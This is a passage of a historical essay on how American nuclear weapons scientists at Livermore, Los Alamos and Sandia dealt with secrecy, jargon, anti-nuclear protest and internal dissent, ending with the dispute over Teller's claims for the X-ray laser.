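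Secret projects could not go on a public résumé, and one man told Rosenthal that the longer people stayed in weapons work, the harder it was to leave. Gusterson said in MIT News that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense". Kirkus Reviews lists the prestige of top-secret work among the attractions that, in Rosenthal's view, encouraged staff to deny moral responsibility. Many of the people she quotes sound more irritated by secrecy than flattered by it. But the irritation may not have made them more receptive to critics, since someone who would struggle to find another job has good reason to hope the critics are wrong.

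### Who knew enough to criticize

Secrecy made it easy for insiders to answer almost any objection by saying that the critic had not seen the evidence. Howard Morland, who opposed the weapons programme, tried to take that answer away by publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In *The H-Bomb Secret*, he argued that the nuclear establishment can carry on as usual when a few designated experts can put topics off limits.

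Critics could also be dismissed simply for using the wrong words. Carol Cohn, a college teacher, attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among "defense intellectuals", the civilian strategists who move between universities, think tanks and government. After learning their vocabulary, she tried asking her questions in ordinary English (Cohn, 1987, *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*). However well informed the questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance", they gave her long and elaborate answers. Cohn was studying strategists, and weapons designers may have been more patient, but a demonstrator was far less likely than she was to sound like an expert.

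Outsiders lacked some relevant facts. An analyst who had seen the American target list for twenty years told Cohn wryly that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories". Cohn could not tell how literally to take this because the list was classified. Whether the weapons are aimed at people matters a good deal to anyone judging whether they are moral. The need-to-know rule presumably kept most bomb designers from seeing the list too, so they were not much better placed than the protesters to answer this question.

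Most of the argument between the laboratories and the freeze campaign did not depend on secrets. No classified document could prove that deterrence would hold for another fifty years. Gusterson told Caldicott that in the late 1980s and early 1990s most people in the laboratories did not know about Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which committed the United States to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. The treaty was public, so protesters could know about this commitment even when weapons designers with Q clearances did not.

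Doctors were probably harder to dismiss than most critics. According to MIT Technology Review, Gusterson thinks they became prominent in the 1980s peace movement partly because they had their own expertise to set against the strategists'. A physician could describe what a bomb would do to a human body without a security clearance, and knew more about it than a physicist did.

### How much of the work was weapons work

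An appeal to stop making bombs only reaches people who think they are making them. Rosenthal found that employees at Los Alamos and Sandia often could not decide whether they were. Nearly all of those in solar or nuclear power research said that none of their work was on weapons, while those who designed weapons or their components put the share at 95 to 100 per cent. Almost everyone else struggled with the question, and her examples, which the Los Alamos Study Group reprints, show how widely their answers could vary.

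Three of these people belonged to one small group at Sandia and worked on the same projects, most of them unclassified. They used an eighty-foot gun to create shock waves and measured the effects on materials and instruments. The group's technician thought they spent three-quarters of their time on weapons work. A new PhD, aged 27, guessed that about 5 per cent of his work was connected to the bomb. An older colleague near the end of his career said it was wrong to ask him to label his work. He supposed someone might say it was all related to weapons because Sandia paid for it, but he maintained that it was all basic research.

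They may all have been honest, because employees defined weapons work differently. Some counted anything the Department of Energy paid for from a weapons budget, others counted only secret work, and others tried to guess whether someone might eventually use their results in a weapon. Hardly any of the shock-wave tests would count if weapons work had to be secret, but most might if it only had to be useful to weapons designers. Employees could also choose whichever definition made them most comfortable. Another Sandia engineer, who simulated weapon components on a computer, decided that this was weapons work, but said he could make other people feel better by telling them that most of the components were safety mechanisms.

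An older scientist at Sandia had no patience with this. He had warned Rosenthal that a newly hired PhD of 27 would tell her he was doing exploratory research and had little to do with weapons. "We weaponize," he said, meaning that Sandia took the nuclear components and made weapons out of them. The laboratory evidently expected its researchers to see the connection eventually, since the young man in the shock-wave group would have to explain within a year or two how his research served the laboratory's main mission.

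The clearest sign that the division of labour affected people's consciences comes from Jerry, the physicist who worked on radiation-hardened microchips and thought weapons design was too close to pulling the trigger. At Los Alamos, where he had worked before, he could easily tell weapons projects from basic research, but he had to keep relating his own research to weapons to get funding, and his moral qualms plagued him. Almost everything at Sandia served weapons in some way, yet he told Rosenthal that he was less bothered there because his managers made the case for funding and he could concentrate on the research. He knew little more than that his chips went into weapons and communications satellites. His work was now closer to the bomb, but he felt better about it, apparently because someone else had to explain the connection. However, he had been at Sandia for only four months, and he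 had also left a laboratory where his funding kept disappearing.

Employees gave Rosenthal two reasons why the question was hard. The first was that nobody can foresee what science will lead to, since research on fusion might produce cheap energy or better bombs. That argument is more convincing for a university physics department than for a laboratory whose main purpose is weapons. The second was that responsibility in a large organization is rarely clear. Someone who designs the bomb's neutron generators might wonder whether he is any more responsible for the bomb than the president, Congress or the voters. One Sandia engineer said that the person who delivered the laboratory's mail was responsible too.

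There is some truth in this, but it does not reduce the engineer's own responsibility, which need not shrink as more people take part. The shares are also unequal. Almost anyone could deliver the mail, but few people can design a neutron generator, so the laboratory would lose much more if they stopped. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos started from the same thought as the engineer but reached a different conclusion. He had never seen anything resembling a bomb or its parts, but he called himself a weapons worker because the laboratory could not run without his job and its purpose was to design nuclear bombs.

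Divided work therefore helps explain why many employees, as Publishers Weekly puts it, saw themselves as working on a tiny, interesting facet of a larger project. It explains much less about the designers, who told Rosenthal that nearly all their work was on weapons. They defended that work with conviction, believing that nobody would ever use the bombs.

### Devices and babies

The designers' vocabulary may also have helped keep criticism at a distance. They said "device" for the bomb, "carbonized" for incinerated and "collateral damage" for killing people, Gusterson told Caldicott. "Device" is a reasonable name for an object packed in instruments at the bottom of a hole in Nevada, since it is not yet a weapon. The words for what the bomb does to people are harder to defend as accurate. According to MIT Technology Review, Gusterson concluded that the scientists had come to think of the human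 body as a set of components that interacted with blast waves and broken glass.

Weapons scientists had been using the language of birth for decades when Gusterson began his interviews. Cohn traces it to December 1942, when the physicist Ernest Lawrence sent a telegram to colleagues in Chicago congratulating "the new parents". Before they knew the first bombs would work, scientists said they hoped for a boy, meaning a bomb that wasn't a dud. In 1952 Edward Teller announced a successful hydrogen bomb test with the words "It's a boy." A designer who joked about postnatal depression in the 1980s had picked up a workplace tradition, so the joke is poor evidence of what he privately felt about the bomb. Cohn warns against inferring people's motives from their imagery, and thinks it more useful to ask what the language does for them.

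Gusterson said that the images of birth could be seen as a form of denial. The scientists replied that people talk about any creative work in this way. That is a good explanation for the images of birth, but it doesn't explain why words for death were missing, since most creative work has no victims to leave out. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, found that scientists at Los Alamos still talked about weapons as living bodies after the Cold War, describing ageing warheads as getting sick, going to the hospital and having autopsies.

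Cohn's account of how the language changed her is more persuasive than any theory about the metaphors. The more she talked like a strategist, the less nuclear war frightened her. She attributed this partly to the effort of mastering the acronyms, which distracted her from the weapons, and partly to the terms themselves, which describe nuclear war from the planners' point of view and leave out what happens to the people being bombed. She also found it harder and harder to express her own values in a vocabulary that did not include, for example, the word "peace".

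Nearly thirty years later, Colleen Larkin read Cohn's article as a student at Wellesley College, and she went on to become a scholar of nuclear strategy. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) admits that despite Cohn's warning, she sometimes caught herself getting frustrated with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon and said little in discussions. She attributes this to her own indoctrination.

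Gusterson lost his nightmares in much the same way. All three are academics describing their own feelings, so their accounts are weak evidence about physicists in a laboratory. They also remained critical of nuclear policy. If the scientists' experience was similar, the language probably calmed their fears without determining what they believed. A designer who spoke it fluently could still have changed his mind about deterrence, but it would have made a demonstrator's alarm seem strange to him.

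### Secrecy and jargon elsewhere

Secrecy and jargon are also common among people whose work doesn't trouble their conscience. Larkin concedes that every field has its jargon, and that most people who use the nuclear kind want to prevent a war. Secrecy had similar effects on people who weren't designing bombs. *Security and the shaping of identity for nuclear specialists* (Johnston, 2011) examines the engineers and technicians who developed nuclear reactors in the United States, Britain and Canada after 1940. Canada had chosen not to build a bomb, but its specialists, like those in the other two countries, worked at isolated sites and published in classified journals, and their governments monitored their politics. Johnston compares the specialists to monks and argues that the secrecy of the early years permanently limited their part in public life.

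Dividing up knowledge also has ordinary purposes. The chemical company Du Pont, which ran the wartime programme to build plutonium-producing reactors, told its engineers what to do but not why, in order to keep the project secret. Its managers disliked the rule because it discouraged independent thought and criticism. They wanted engineers to be critical because a mistake at a reactor could have been catastrophic.

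These comparisons are evidence against treating secrecy and euphemism as symptoms of guilt. A laboratory would have had guards, clearances and acronyms even if every employee had been at ease. But these practices could still have affected how people heard criticism. If secrecy kept reactor engineers out of public debate, it could have done the same to bomb designers, even if neither group felt guilty.

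A bigger difficulty for Gusterson's account is that people with serious doubts worked under the same rules. The young engineer who turned down his dream job at Sandia didn't want to work with "bombheads", as he called colleagues who were devoted to the bomb, and he told Rosenthal that he had been depressed for weeks on end. He presumably had a Q clearance, like all regular staff. The security made things worse for a scientist there who worked on nuclear waste. He found it oppressive to go to work past barbed wire, electrified fences and machine-gun nests. Every so often a forklift went by carrying a missile, and he wondered what he was doing there.

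## What weapons scientists said about demonstrators, and whether protest strengthened their resolve

On the day of the largest blockade, in June 1982, Jack Kahn, an associate director at Livermore, spoke politely about the protesters sitting in the road. He told The Christian Science Monitor that employees and protesters had similar goals but took very different approaches, and that peace required talks "from a point of strength".

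Kahn accepted that the protesters meant well and moved the argument to strategy, where a weapons laboratory could claim to know more than a student or a bookseller. He didn't address the freeze campaign's main point, that the pursuit of strength was itself the danger. He was also speaking for Livermore while reporters were at its gates, so his courtesy is good evidence of how the laboratory wanted to appear, but much weaker evidence of what the physicists stopped in their cars were thinking.

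### Managers, clerks and designers

After the second mass blockade a year later, Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said it had had little effect on the work or the employees, who he said felt strongly that they were serving the country's best interests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stiff penalties force review of antinuclear strategy* reported that most employees asked about weapons work gave the same answer almost word for word. They may all have believed it, but they may also have picked up the phrase from their managers, or chosen a safe answer because they had security clearances and were talking to a journalist.

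Employees who did no design work could give a different answer. A former senior employee who had left Livermore and joined the freeze movement told the newspaper that when he asked people how they felt about working at a place that made nuclear weapons, they quickly replied that they had nothing to do with weapons and only filed papers, or something similar. He thought such answers often hid growing doubt. That may be true of some of them, but a filing clerk could also have been describing the job accurately. Either way, a demonstrator's appeal to stop building bombs would not persuade the clerk, who did not build them, or Batzel, who was proud of the work.

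Los Alamos had no mass blockades in these years, but some of its employees encountered crowds at the Nevada test site. One of them, an instrument specialist named Krenzien, told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project in 2005 that large groups of protesters gathered beside a cattle guard just off the highway and shouted and screamed as buses and cars passed. He said they were usually smart enough to stay out of the middle of the road. They made drivers slow down, which he thought might have been a good thing.

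Krenzien told stories about trespassers with more amusement than anger. He had heard that some protesters once got onto the site before a test and walked to the wrong hole, so the security helicopters never saw them. He thought they were lucky, because some tests shook the ground hard enough to break a leg. He warned that this might be hearsay. Another time, an engineer found French coins on the doorstep of his building, deep inside the site. The two men never made anything of it, and Krenzien believed the engineer still had them.

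The prospect of questions from acquaintances seems to have made him more uncomfortable than the crowds did, perhaps because he would have to see those people again. He and his wife tended not to tell people in Las Vegas where he worked, partly for security and partly because someone might ask why he did that work. Nobody had confronted him directly, but he sometimes sensed that people he met thought the testing should stop.

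Managers did worry that employees would lose their tempers. *Use common sense when dealing with protesters* (1996), a notice to laboratory staff about a blockade planned for Gandhi's birthday, told employees to wait if they found the road blocked and not to remove the obstacle themselves. Bill Sprouse, of the laboratory's Special Projects Office, acknowledged that the First Amendment protected protest, but warned that when the media were present, protesters sometimes wanted a confrontation that would make employees look bad. The notice doesn't name the laboratory and came long after the mass blockades, so it can't show how angry Livermore's commuters were in 1982. It does show managers treating a demonstration as a problem of traffic and publicity, without explaining what the demonstrators wanted.

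Designers were more likely to say that their critics didn't know enough. The young physicists Broad interviewed at Livermore complained that most critics were uninformed about their projects and the merits of missile defence. Thomas Weaver, who ran the laboratory's X-ray laser programme, called it simplistic to regard work on any weapon as intrinsically evil. Gusterson told Caldicott that people elsewhere on the political spectrum had long dismissed the movement to abolish nuclear weapons as naive and idealistic. The designers' complaint was therefore common, but they had an unusual advantage in making it because secrecy kept their critics from learning more.

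A related charge was that opponents were reacting to something unpleasant rather than dangerous. In *Earth Day at Livermore is Like Brotherhood Week at Auschwitz* (1981), Adrianne Aron, a psychologist and anti-nuclear activist, describes hearing a mild version of it at the laboratory's Earth Day exhibition. She asked a chemist there why the exhibition left out plutonium, when a leak had come to light just a week earlier. The chemist smiled, said that a piece of paper could stop plutonium's radiation, and added that nobody likes radiation, as though the exhibition had merely avoided an unpopular subject.

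The chemist was right that paper stops the alpha particles plutonium emits, as Aron knew. The outer layer of skin stops them too. But a speck of plutonium that someone has breathed in irradiates the lung from the inside, so the chemist had answered the less serious worry. She also said that heart disease ran in her family and concerned her more than radiation did, which was a reasonable view of her own health. Aron called all of this denial. The title of Aron's piece shows that she didn't arrive with an open mind, and the two women were discussing contamination, not the ethics of the bomb. Still, a scientist used to explaining away one public fear could easily have treated the fear of nuclear war the same way.

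Some weapons scientists were willing to argue with opponents, especially those who could follow the physics. Thomas Ramos, the designer who debated Gusterson at a high school, worked on the X-ray laser in the 1980s. The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe had written that the device could not work, partly because he thought one of the numbers in Livermore's calculations was wrong by a factor of ten. The laboratory invited him in to compare results. Ramos told Zierler that he ran his own computer program to prepare for the visit, and that Bethe looked at the evidence and accepted Livermore's figure. This is only Ramos's account, and the visit settled a question of atomic physics, not whether anyone should build the weapon. But Bethe got an answer to his objection from the people doing the work, and few of the people arrested at the gate did.

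Officials occasionally met activists who had no such credentials. During the first Lenten vigil at the Nevada test site, the organisers invited Mahlon Gates, a general involved in running the site, to their Las Vegas office and served him cookies and lemonade. Anne Symens-Bucher, one of the hosts, told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that she learned a good deal from the conversation about why people like him disagreed with her. Gates had learned to trust his country during the Second World War, while she had grown up with Vietnam and Watergate and couldn't understand how anyone trusted the government blindly. They met only once, and she doesn't claim to have changed his mind.

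### Fear on both sides of the fence

Gusterson thought the scientists and the activists had more in common than either group supposed. In *Nuclear Rites*, as MIT Technology Review summarises it, he argues that both had to manage the same feeling of physical vulnerability. Weapons scientists had to repress it to do their jobs, while activists had to embrace it because the laboratory's business would otherwise have seemed quite ordinary. According to the University of California Press, he also concludes that both cultures reflected the hopes and anxieties of an increasingly threatened middle class.

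The activists' own accounts support his description of them. Aron went to Livermore as one of the "little exercises" she had set herself since the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, to keep from slipping back into denial. In the early 1980s Symens-Bucher joined about fifteen other people on a retreat led by the writer Joanna Macy, who taught that people shut out grief about nuclear weapons because they think it will break their hearts, and who wanted them to let it in. Aron and Symens-Bucher were both working to stay upset, which they saw as facing reality.

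The scientists' half of the comparison is harder to establish. Gusterson told Caldicott that Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who opposed nuclear weapons, described the scientists' belief that nobody would ever use the weapons as a form of denial. But a physicist who has buried his fear and one who has calmly decided that war is unlikely will both say that they sleep well. A theory that treats calm as evidence of buried fear can explain almost any answer an interviewer gets. Aron conceded in her article that she thought everyone needed a certain amount of denial, because a person who gave the nuclear danger the attention it deserved could attend to nothing else. If so, the scientists were doing what most people do, though they worked on the weapons themselves.

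One man does fit the theory well. At a conference Symens-Bucher had organised, an elderly scientist, whom she calls Paul (not his real name), told her that he was the guy who had made the hydrogen bomb and that he had no regrets. She asked him to lunch, and over the next four days he told her more than he had ever told anyone, including his wife. He said he could not live with himself if he let himself believe he had killed hundreds of thousands of people. By the end of the week he was in tears as he described one of the weapons he had developed.

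Paul was nearly eighty, and he had other reasons for grief. He had also worked on Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. His son was one of the men who sprayed it, and later became ill. The story comes from an activist who had trained for more than two years in a method of sympathetic listening and already believed that such pain lay behind the denials. It is still good evidence that one weapons scientist could say "no regrets" to a stranger while feeling something very different, but we can't tell from it how many others were like him.

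Paul Loeb objected to the other half of the comparison in his review of the book. The activists he had interviewed said they feared for the world they would leave behind rather than for themselves, since they would die of something anyway. They said they kept going because they felt responsible for something larger than their own lives. The correction is fair, but it makes the two groups more alike, because weapons scientists also said they were protecting other people.

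### "Weapons of life"

The young physicists of Livermore's O Group, a small team that Broad interviewed in January 1984, went further than Kahn. None of them had ever seen a nuclear explosion, and they said they wanted to end the nuclear arms race, as the protesters did.

Their best-known project was the X-ray laser. A small nuclear bomb at its centre would pump energy into surrounding rods, which would turn some of it into beams of X-rays. The beams would travel thousands of miles through space at the speed of light and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for defences that would make nuclear missiles useless, and the physicists took his speech to mean they should work faster. His proposal soon became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars".

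Lawrence West, who was 28, explained the ethics of this to Broad most fully. He had been a Boy Scout, grew up an Episcopalian and graduated at the top of his class from the California Institute of Technology. He arrived at Livermore with reservations about weapons and spent most of his six years there on supercomputers, but by 1984 he was willing to work on weapons full time. He said the laser would be useless against a city because X-rays cannot get far through the atmosphere, so it could only hit objects in space. He called such devices "anti-weapons" and said he was looking for better ways to kill arms, not people.

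Broad then asked him about the pope's recent plea that scientists leave their "laboratories and factories of death". West didn't think it applied to him. He said he and his colleagues were working on "weapons of life" that would save people from the weapons of death. He couldn't understand why everyone in the world wasn't looking for ways to eliminate nuclear war.

An older colleague who believed in deterrence had to tell the pope that terrible weapons kept the peace, but West could agree that the weapons were terrible and say that he was getting rid of them. He could even accuse the protesters of doing too little. Members of the group said that many people worried about the bomb, but that they themselves intended to do something about it. West said he would have to wait for treaties, while a physicist could start on the technology at once.

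Some in the group gave a more complicated view. Weaver said that technology would not be enough without arms control and talks between governments, but that governments were less likely to talk without technical advances to motivate them. Roderick Hyde, who at 31 was one of the senior members, himself raised the problem that a defence using nuclear explosions would have to act within minutes, and only the president could authorise it. An enemy might kill the president or, more effectively, keep him alive but unable to communicate.

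The critics' main objection to a missile shield was that some missiles would always get through. Even a shield that stopped 98 per cent of the Soviet arsenal would let through about 200 warheads, enough to devastate the major American cities. Lowell Wood, the founder and leader of O Group, replied that Soviet planners couldn't know which warheads would get through, or whether those would hit cities or missile silos in wheat fields, and that this uncertainty would make them think harder before they attacked.

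Wood's reply is a respectable argument for deterrence, under which the Soviet Union would keep its missiles and the United States would remain vulnerable to them. But West had promised to eliminate offensive weapons. If the best available shield only made the Soviet Union hesitate, West's "weapons of life" were much more like the older designers' warheads than he believed.

Ramos, who did some of the experimental work on the X-ray laser, used the same argument as Wood to defend a leaky shield but was less sure that anyone should want one. He told Zierler that he and some colleagues had calculated how quickly the laser would have to reach space. If missiles were fired from a submarine off the coast, it would have less than a minute, and he could see no defence against them. He also expected the Soviet Union to copy any American advance within about five years, so the United States had to ask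 whether it would be better off if both sides had the weapon. Ramos didn't know whether it would.

Scientists of all ages at Livermore told Broad that they would continue the research even if nobody ever built a defence with it, because it helped them understand what the Russians were probably doing. West said the number of new weapon designs was limited only by one's creativity, and that he had loved the group from the first day. The members also enjoyed black humour, and borrowed a slogan from a florist's commercial to say that Livermore's bombs were the way to "send the very best", according to the extract from Broad's book in Interview Magazine. Peter Hagelstein, the group's most celebrated inventor, eventually left.

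Critics suspected that the laboratory was promoting defensive weapons to ease pressure on Congress to support a freeze. The dates suggest that the idea did not originate as a response to protest. According to Ramos, a Livermore physicist named George Chapline thought of the weapon after hearing a Soviet scientist lecture on X-ray lasers in Moscow, as an older missile defence programme was ending. Broad puts the first success at about 1980, two years before the mass blockades. The protests may well have made the idea more attractive to politicians. The protests and the pope also gave the young physicists moral language to use in their replies, and West based his phrase directly on the pope's. Criticism seems to have affected how West described the work more than the work itself.

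Something similar happened at Los Alamos after the Cold War. During the 1980s, peace activists had organised exchanges between Americans and Soviet citizens in the hope of undermining the arms race. In the 1990s Los Alamos became a sister city of Arzamas-16, a town where Russian scientists designed nuclear weapons. The towns exchanged delegations, their children became pen pals, and Los Alamos raised $10,000 for medical aid. Gusterson, in *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, finds the resemblance to the activists' exchanges eerie. The later exchanges, however, brought together two groups of people who meant to continue their weapons work.

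### Whether the crowds hardened anyone

After more than twenty years of protest, Symens-Bucher came to believe that demonstrating at a laboratory made its employees defend it more fiercely. Her group had tried to be kind, and made signs telling the workers that the protesters loved them and only disliked what they did. She decided that most workers could never make that distinction, and said that merely standing there in opposition would create resistance and defensiveness.

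She had little reason to invent this, since it counted against her life's work. But for most of those years she had seen only the workers' buses going past. She inferred their defensiveness partly from Paul, who she felt would never have approached her when she was younger and more certain of being right. Her experience with Paul is a reason to think that a gentler manner helps people talk, but it isn't evidence that the crowds made anyone more committed.

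If protest did strengthen commitment, Livermore employees should have been surer of their work after the blockades than before, and the change should have been larger among people stuck in the traffic than among colleagues on holiday that week. Nobody can properly test these two predictions without surveys from before and after the blockades. The change should also have been larger at Livermore than at Los Alamos, where few people had to drive past a crowd, and it should have faded as the demonstrations shrank after 1983.

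Each side's claims about morale at the time suited its own position. Tamara Thompson of the Livermore Action Group told The Christian Science Monitor in 1983 that many workers were re-examining what they did, that more of them were leaving and that morale was low. Batzel saw little effect. Neither is reported to have given a figure for turnover, which a laboratory can count. But neither claimed that the protests had made employees more determined, and Batzel would have had good reason to say so if he had noticed it.

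The comparison with Los Alamos gives little support to the idea that protest strengthened scientists' resolve, since later interviewers found the same faith in deterrence there. Scientists at Los Alamos evidently became convinced without a blockade. The two towns differ in too many other ways, including politics and remoteness, for the comparison to rule out an effect at Livermore. But if the effect had been large, interviewers might have noticed a difference.

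The timing also suggests other causes. Ramos remembered the Livermore of the 1980s as a place with energy and a strong sense of purpose. The protests peaked early in that decade, but the laboratory was also expanding then, which might have raised morale. He joined in 1981, when Livermore was hiring because President Carter had revived the weapons programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Its budget was already $368 million in 1980, and Aron expected it to grow under Reagan. By January 1984 more than 100 people were working on the X-ray laser alone. Young physicists who believed that the president had asked them to save the country had reason to feel that their work mattered, even without protests.

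Ramos told Zierler that morale fell in the 1990s as the laboratory's purpose became unclear. Able recruits asked what its mission was and didn't get a clear answer, and talented people drifted into other research or left. He blamed the end of testing and the lack of a new goal. The crowds of protesters were also much smaller by then, but his account gives little reason to think that losing opponents weakened the scientists' resolve. He talked at length about what had raised and lowered morale, and he traced his own unhappiness in the late 1980s to politics inside the X-ray laser programme. Funding doesn't fully explain morale either. Gusterson said in his TEDx talk that the country had come to spend more on nuclear weapons research than its Cold War average, yet Ramos still thought in 2021 that the laboratory needed to recover its earlier sense of direction.

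Selection could also have made the staff look more determined without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 70 of every 100 employees were convinced the work was right and 30 had doubts. If ten of the doubters resigned and ten convinced people replaced them, the share of believers would rise from 70 to 80 per cent. The former senior employee expected protest to weaken the laboratory over the long term by making it harder to recruit bright young scientists, and it might have. But the people who still applied would have been those whom the protests bothered least, so the staff would also have become more united.

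Researchers have tested whether people cling harder to a belief when someone challenges it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. This became known as the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with five experiments and more than 10,100 participants. Participants read a misleading claim by a politician, some also read accurate figures that contradicted it, and all then said what they believed. Wood and Porter tested 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divide the parties, and found none on which the correction made people more likely to believe the false claim.

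Those results are a reason not to assume that challenging a belief generally strengthens it. They are less useful for predicting how an employee will react to a crowd of protesters. The participants read a short text alone, with no salary or friendships at stake. They were also judging facts that somebody could look up, unlike the scientists' belief that deterrence worked. An employee might have accepted every figure on a protester's leaflet about the size of the arsenal and still thought the arsenal was necessary.

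*When in Doubt, Shout!* (2010) suggests that people can argue harder for a belief when they have become less sure of it. David Gal and Derek Rucker ran three experiments in which they shook people's confidence and then measured how hard those people tried to persuade others. In one, 88 students wrote down their views on testing products on animals, some with their usual hand and some with the other, which makes people less confident of what they have written. Students who used the wrong hand then tried harder to persuade someone, provided that they cared about the subject. Across the experiments, people were also more inclined to advocate their beliefs when they thought the listener was open-minded.

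If weapons scientists behaved like Gal and Rucker's students, an outsider could easily mistake doubt for resolve. West, who had arrived with reservations, defended his work at length to a receptive reporter, but he may just have been a talkative young man who loved his job. The employees who gave the Monitor the same short answer in 1983 seem less like the students, because they made little effort to persuade anyone. A blockader who had already chosen to go to jail was unlikely to be receptive, so on this evidence employees would have been more likely to argue their case to a visiting anthropologist than to the crowd. However, the experiments lasted only minutes and measured advocacy, not commitment to a career.

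Protest may also harden scientists' opinions by making them angry. *The emotions of nuclear experts*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that it must be extremely frustrating to spend a career on a sophisticated technology and then be accused of incompetence and deceit. It adds that isolation makes it easier to dislike outsiders who threaten the group, and that angry people are quicker to blame others. The article is about the nuclear industry, and it offers these as possibilities for experts to reflect on, not as measurements. Livermore's scientists were isolated, and Gusterson thought that their passion for invention, which predated the outside criticism, held them together when outsiders questioned their mission.

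Even his interviews could not have settled whether protest strengthened the scientists' resolve. He recorded more than 100 scientists and asked them, among other things, how they felt about anti-nuclear protesters, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002). He valued these life stories for what they revealed about people's inner lives, but warned against treating them as objective because memory shifts too much. A designer who said in 1988 that the blockades had made him more certain might have been sincere but wrong about how certain he was in 1981.

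The crowds probably changed most employees very little. One of the demonstrators from June 1982 thought so too. He and his fellow prisoners had spent several exhilarating days in the county jail imagining what Livermore's scientists could do for human needs instead. Ten years later, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?*, he admitted that few of their ideas had made it into the laboratory. Krenzien thought testing was important throughout the Cold War, and began to wonder why the country was still doing it only when the Soviet Union collapsed. He didn't mention the protesters at the cattle guard as a reason for either opinion.

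Protests may have weakened the resolve of a few people. The former senior employee doubted that any single demonstration made a noticeable difference, but he thought that years of them wore people down, and he said they had worn him down.

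## Critics who stayed inside and scientists who left

Employees who came to doubt the laboratories responded in very different ways. One publicly criticised Livermore for two decades and kept working there until he retired. Another left quietly for a university and refused to say why, and a third announced his resignation at a press conference. Their complaints also differed, and several of the best-known critics did not object to designing bombs.

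### Critics on the payroll

Hugh DeWitt spent most of his first eighteen years at Livermore doing the kind of physics that university professors publish. In the mid-1970s he came to believe that the American weapons establishment wanted to keep the arms race going indefinitely, and he began saying so in public.

His 1989 article supports this with the history of the test treaties. Laboratory managers opposed the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests but accepted it once they knew they could go on testing underground. They disliked the 150-kiloton limit per test that the superpowers agreed on in the 1970s, but accepted it because it barely restricted the design of new warheads. When Congress considered a limit as low as one kiloton, DeWitt wrote, the laboratories used every form of legal opposition and sometimes illegal lobbying. His theory predicts this pattern, but managers who sincerely believed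 that deterrence depended on testing would have behaved in much the same way, so the treaties alone don't reveal their motives.

In 1979 DeWitt helped The Progressive fight a Department of Energy lawsuit to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The judge blocked publication, citing an affidavit from Hans Bethe. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the magazine's managing editor obtained affidavits from DeWitt and from Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer who became the star witness for the defence. Kidder had seen the evidence, so nobody could dismiss him as uninformed. The government dropped the case after six months.

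DeWitt paid "a heavy price" at Livermore for this and his other public stands, according to an obituary by fellow physicists (Gould 2014, *Hugh Edgar DeWitt*). DeWitt himself wrote, more mildly, that the laboratory had not welcomed his role as an internal critic and that it had not done much for his career. He probably missed out on promotion, since he had noticed that people who disagreed with the managers did not rise. But he kept his job for more than 39 years, and after he retired in 1996 he continued his research there as a visiting scientist.

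Kidder's main dispute with the laboratory was about nuclear testing. Warheads deteriorate as they age, and Livermore argued that it had to explode some to be sure old ones would still work. Kidder disagreed in a report for Congress. He argued that because the designs had already worked in Nevada, factories could replace each ageing warhead with a new copy, and experienced designers could judge any problems that came up. His plan depended on factories being able to make faithful copies and on experienced designers still being available.

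In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson calls Kidder the only person inside the laboratory who publicly dissented on testing. DeWitt also supported a test ban, but he had never designed a weapon, so managers could more easily dismiss him. The managers won the argument in the late 1980s. In May 1993, after the Cold War, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited Kidder and two physicists from outside the laboratories to argue against the laboratory directors in front of her. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended. Their accounts differ, but all agreed that the meeting went badly for the directors.

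Kidder later criticised stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing. He had wanted exact copies of tested designs, but under stewardship scientists changed the warheads as they refurbished them, then vouched for the results themselves. Throughout, he wanted weapons that worked and thought the laboratory was wrong about how to get them. Protesters who wanted to end testing could quote him, but his criticism did not support the view that designing the weapons was wrong.

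### The X-ray laser dispute

Roy Woodruff had far more power than DeWitt or Kidder. He was the associate director in charge of Livermore's weapons work, including the X-ray laser. His dispute was with Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, and Lowell Wood, who led O Group, over what they were telling the government about the laser.

The dispute began in December 1983, when Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Livermore's scientists used computer models to predict what their instruments would record in a nuclear test, and if the readings matched, they concluded that they understood the physics. Woodruff drafted a correction that described the match as "solid qualitative agreement", which was looser, and said that many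 questions about the physics remained and that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist himself, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and so would not misread Teller's letter.

A year later Teller made much bigger claims. Some of the scientists now had an idea for a far brighter version of the original Excalibur design. Nobody had tried this version, Super-Excalibur, in a nuclear test. Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He wrote that at current funding even the original Excalibur would not reach its intended brightness before the end of the century.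 About $150 million a year might get it there sooner, and a complete weapon would cost several billion dollars more.

Batzel did not want this letter sent either. He said he had no problem with Woodruff's technical comments but objected to his discussing budgets with an ambassador. Woodruff instead talked to Nitze in person for about two hours and left nothing in writing. He never got to see the national security adviser or the director of the CIA, who had also heard the optimistic version.

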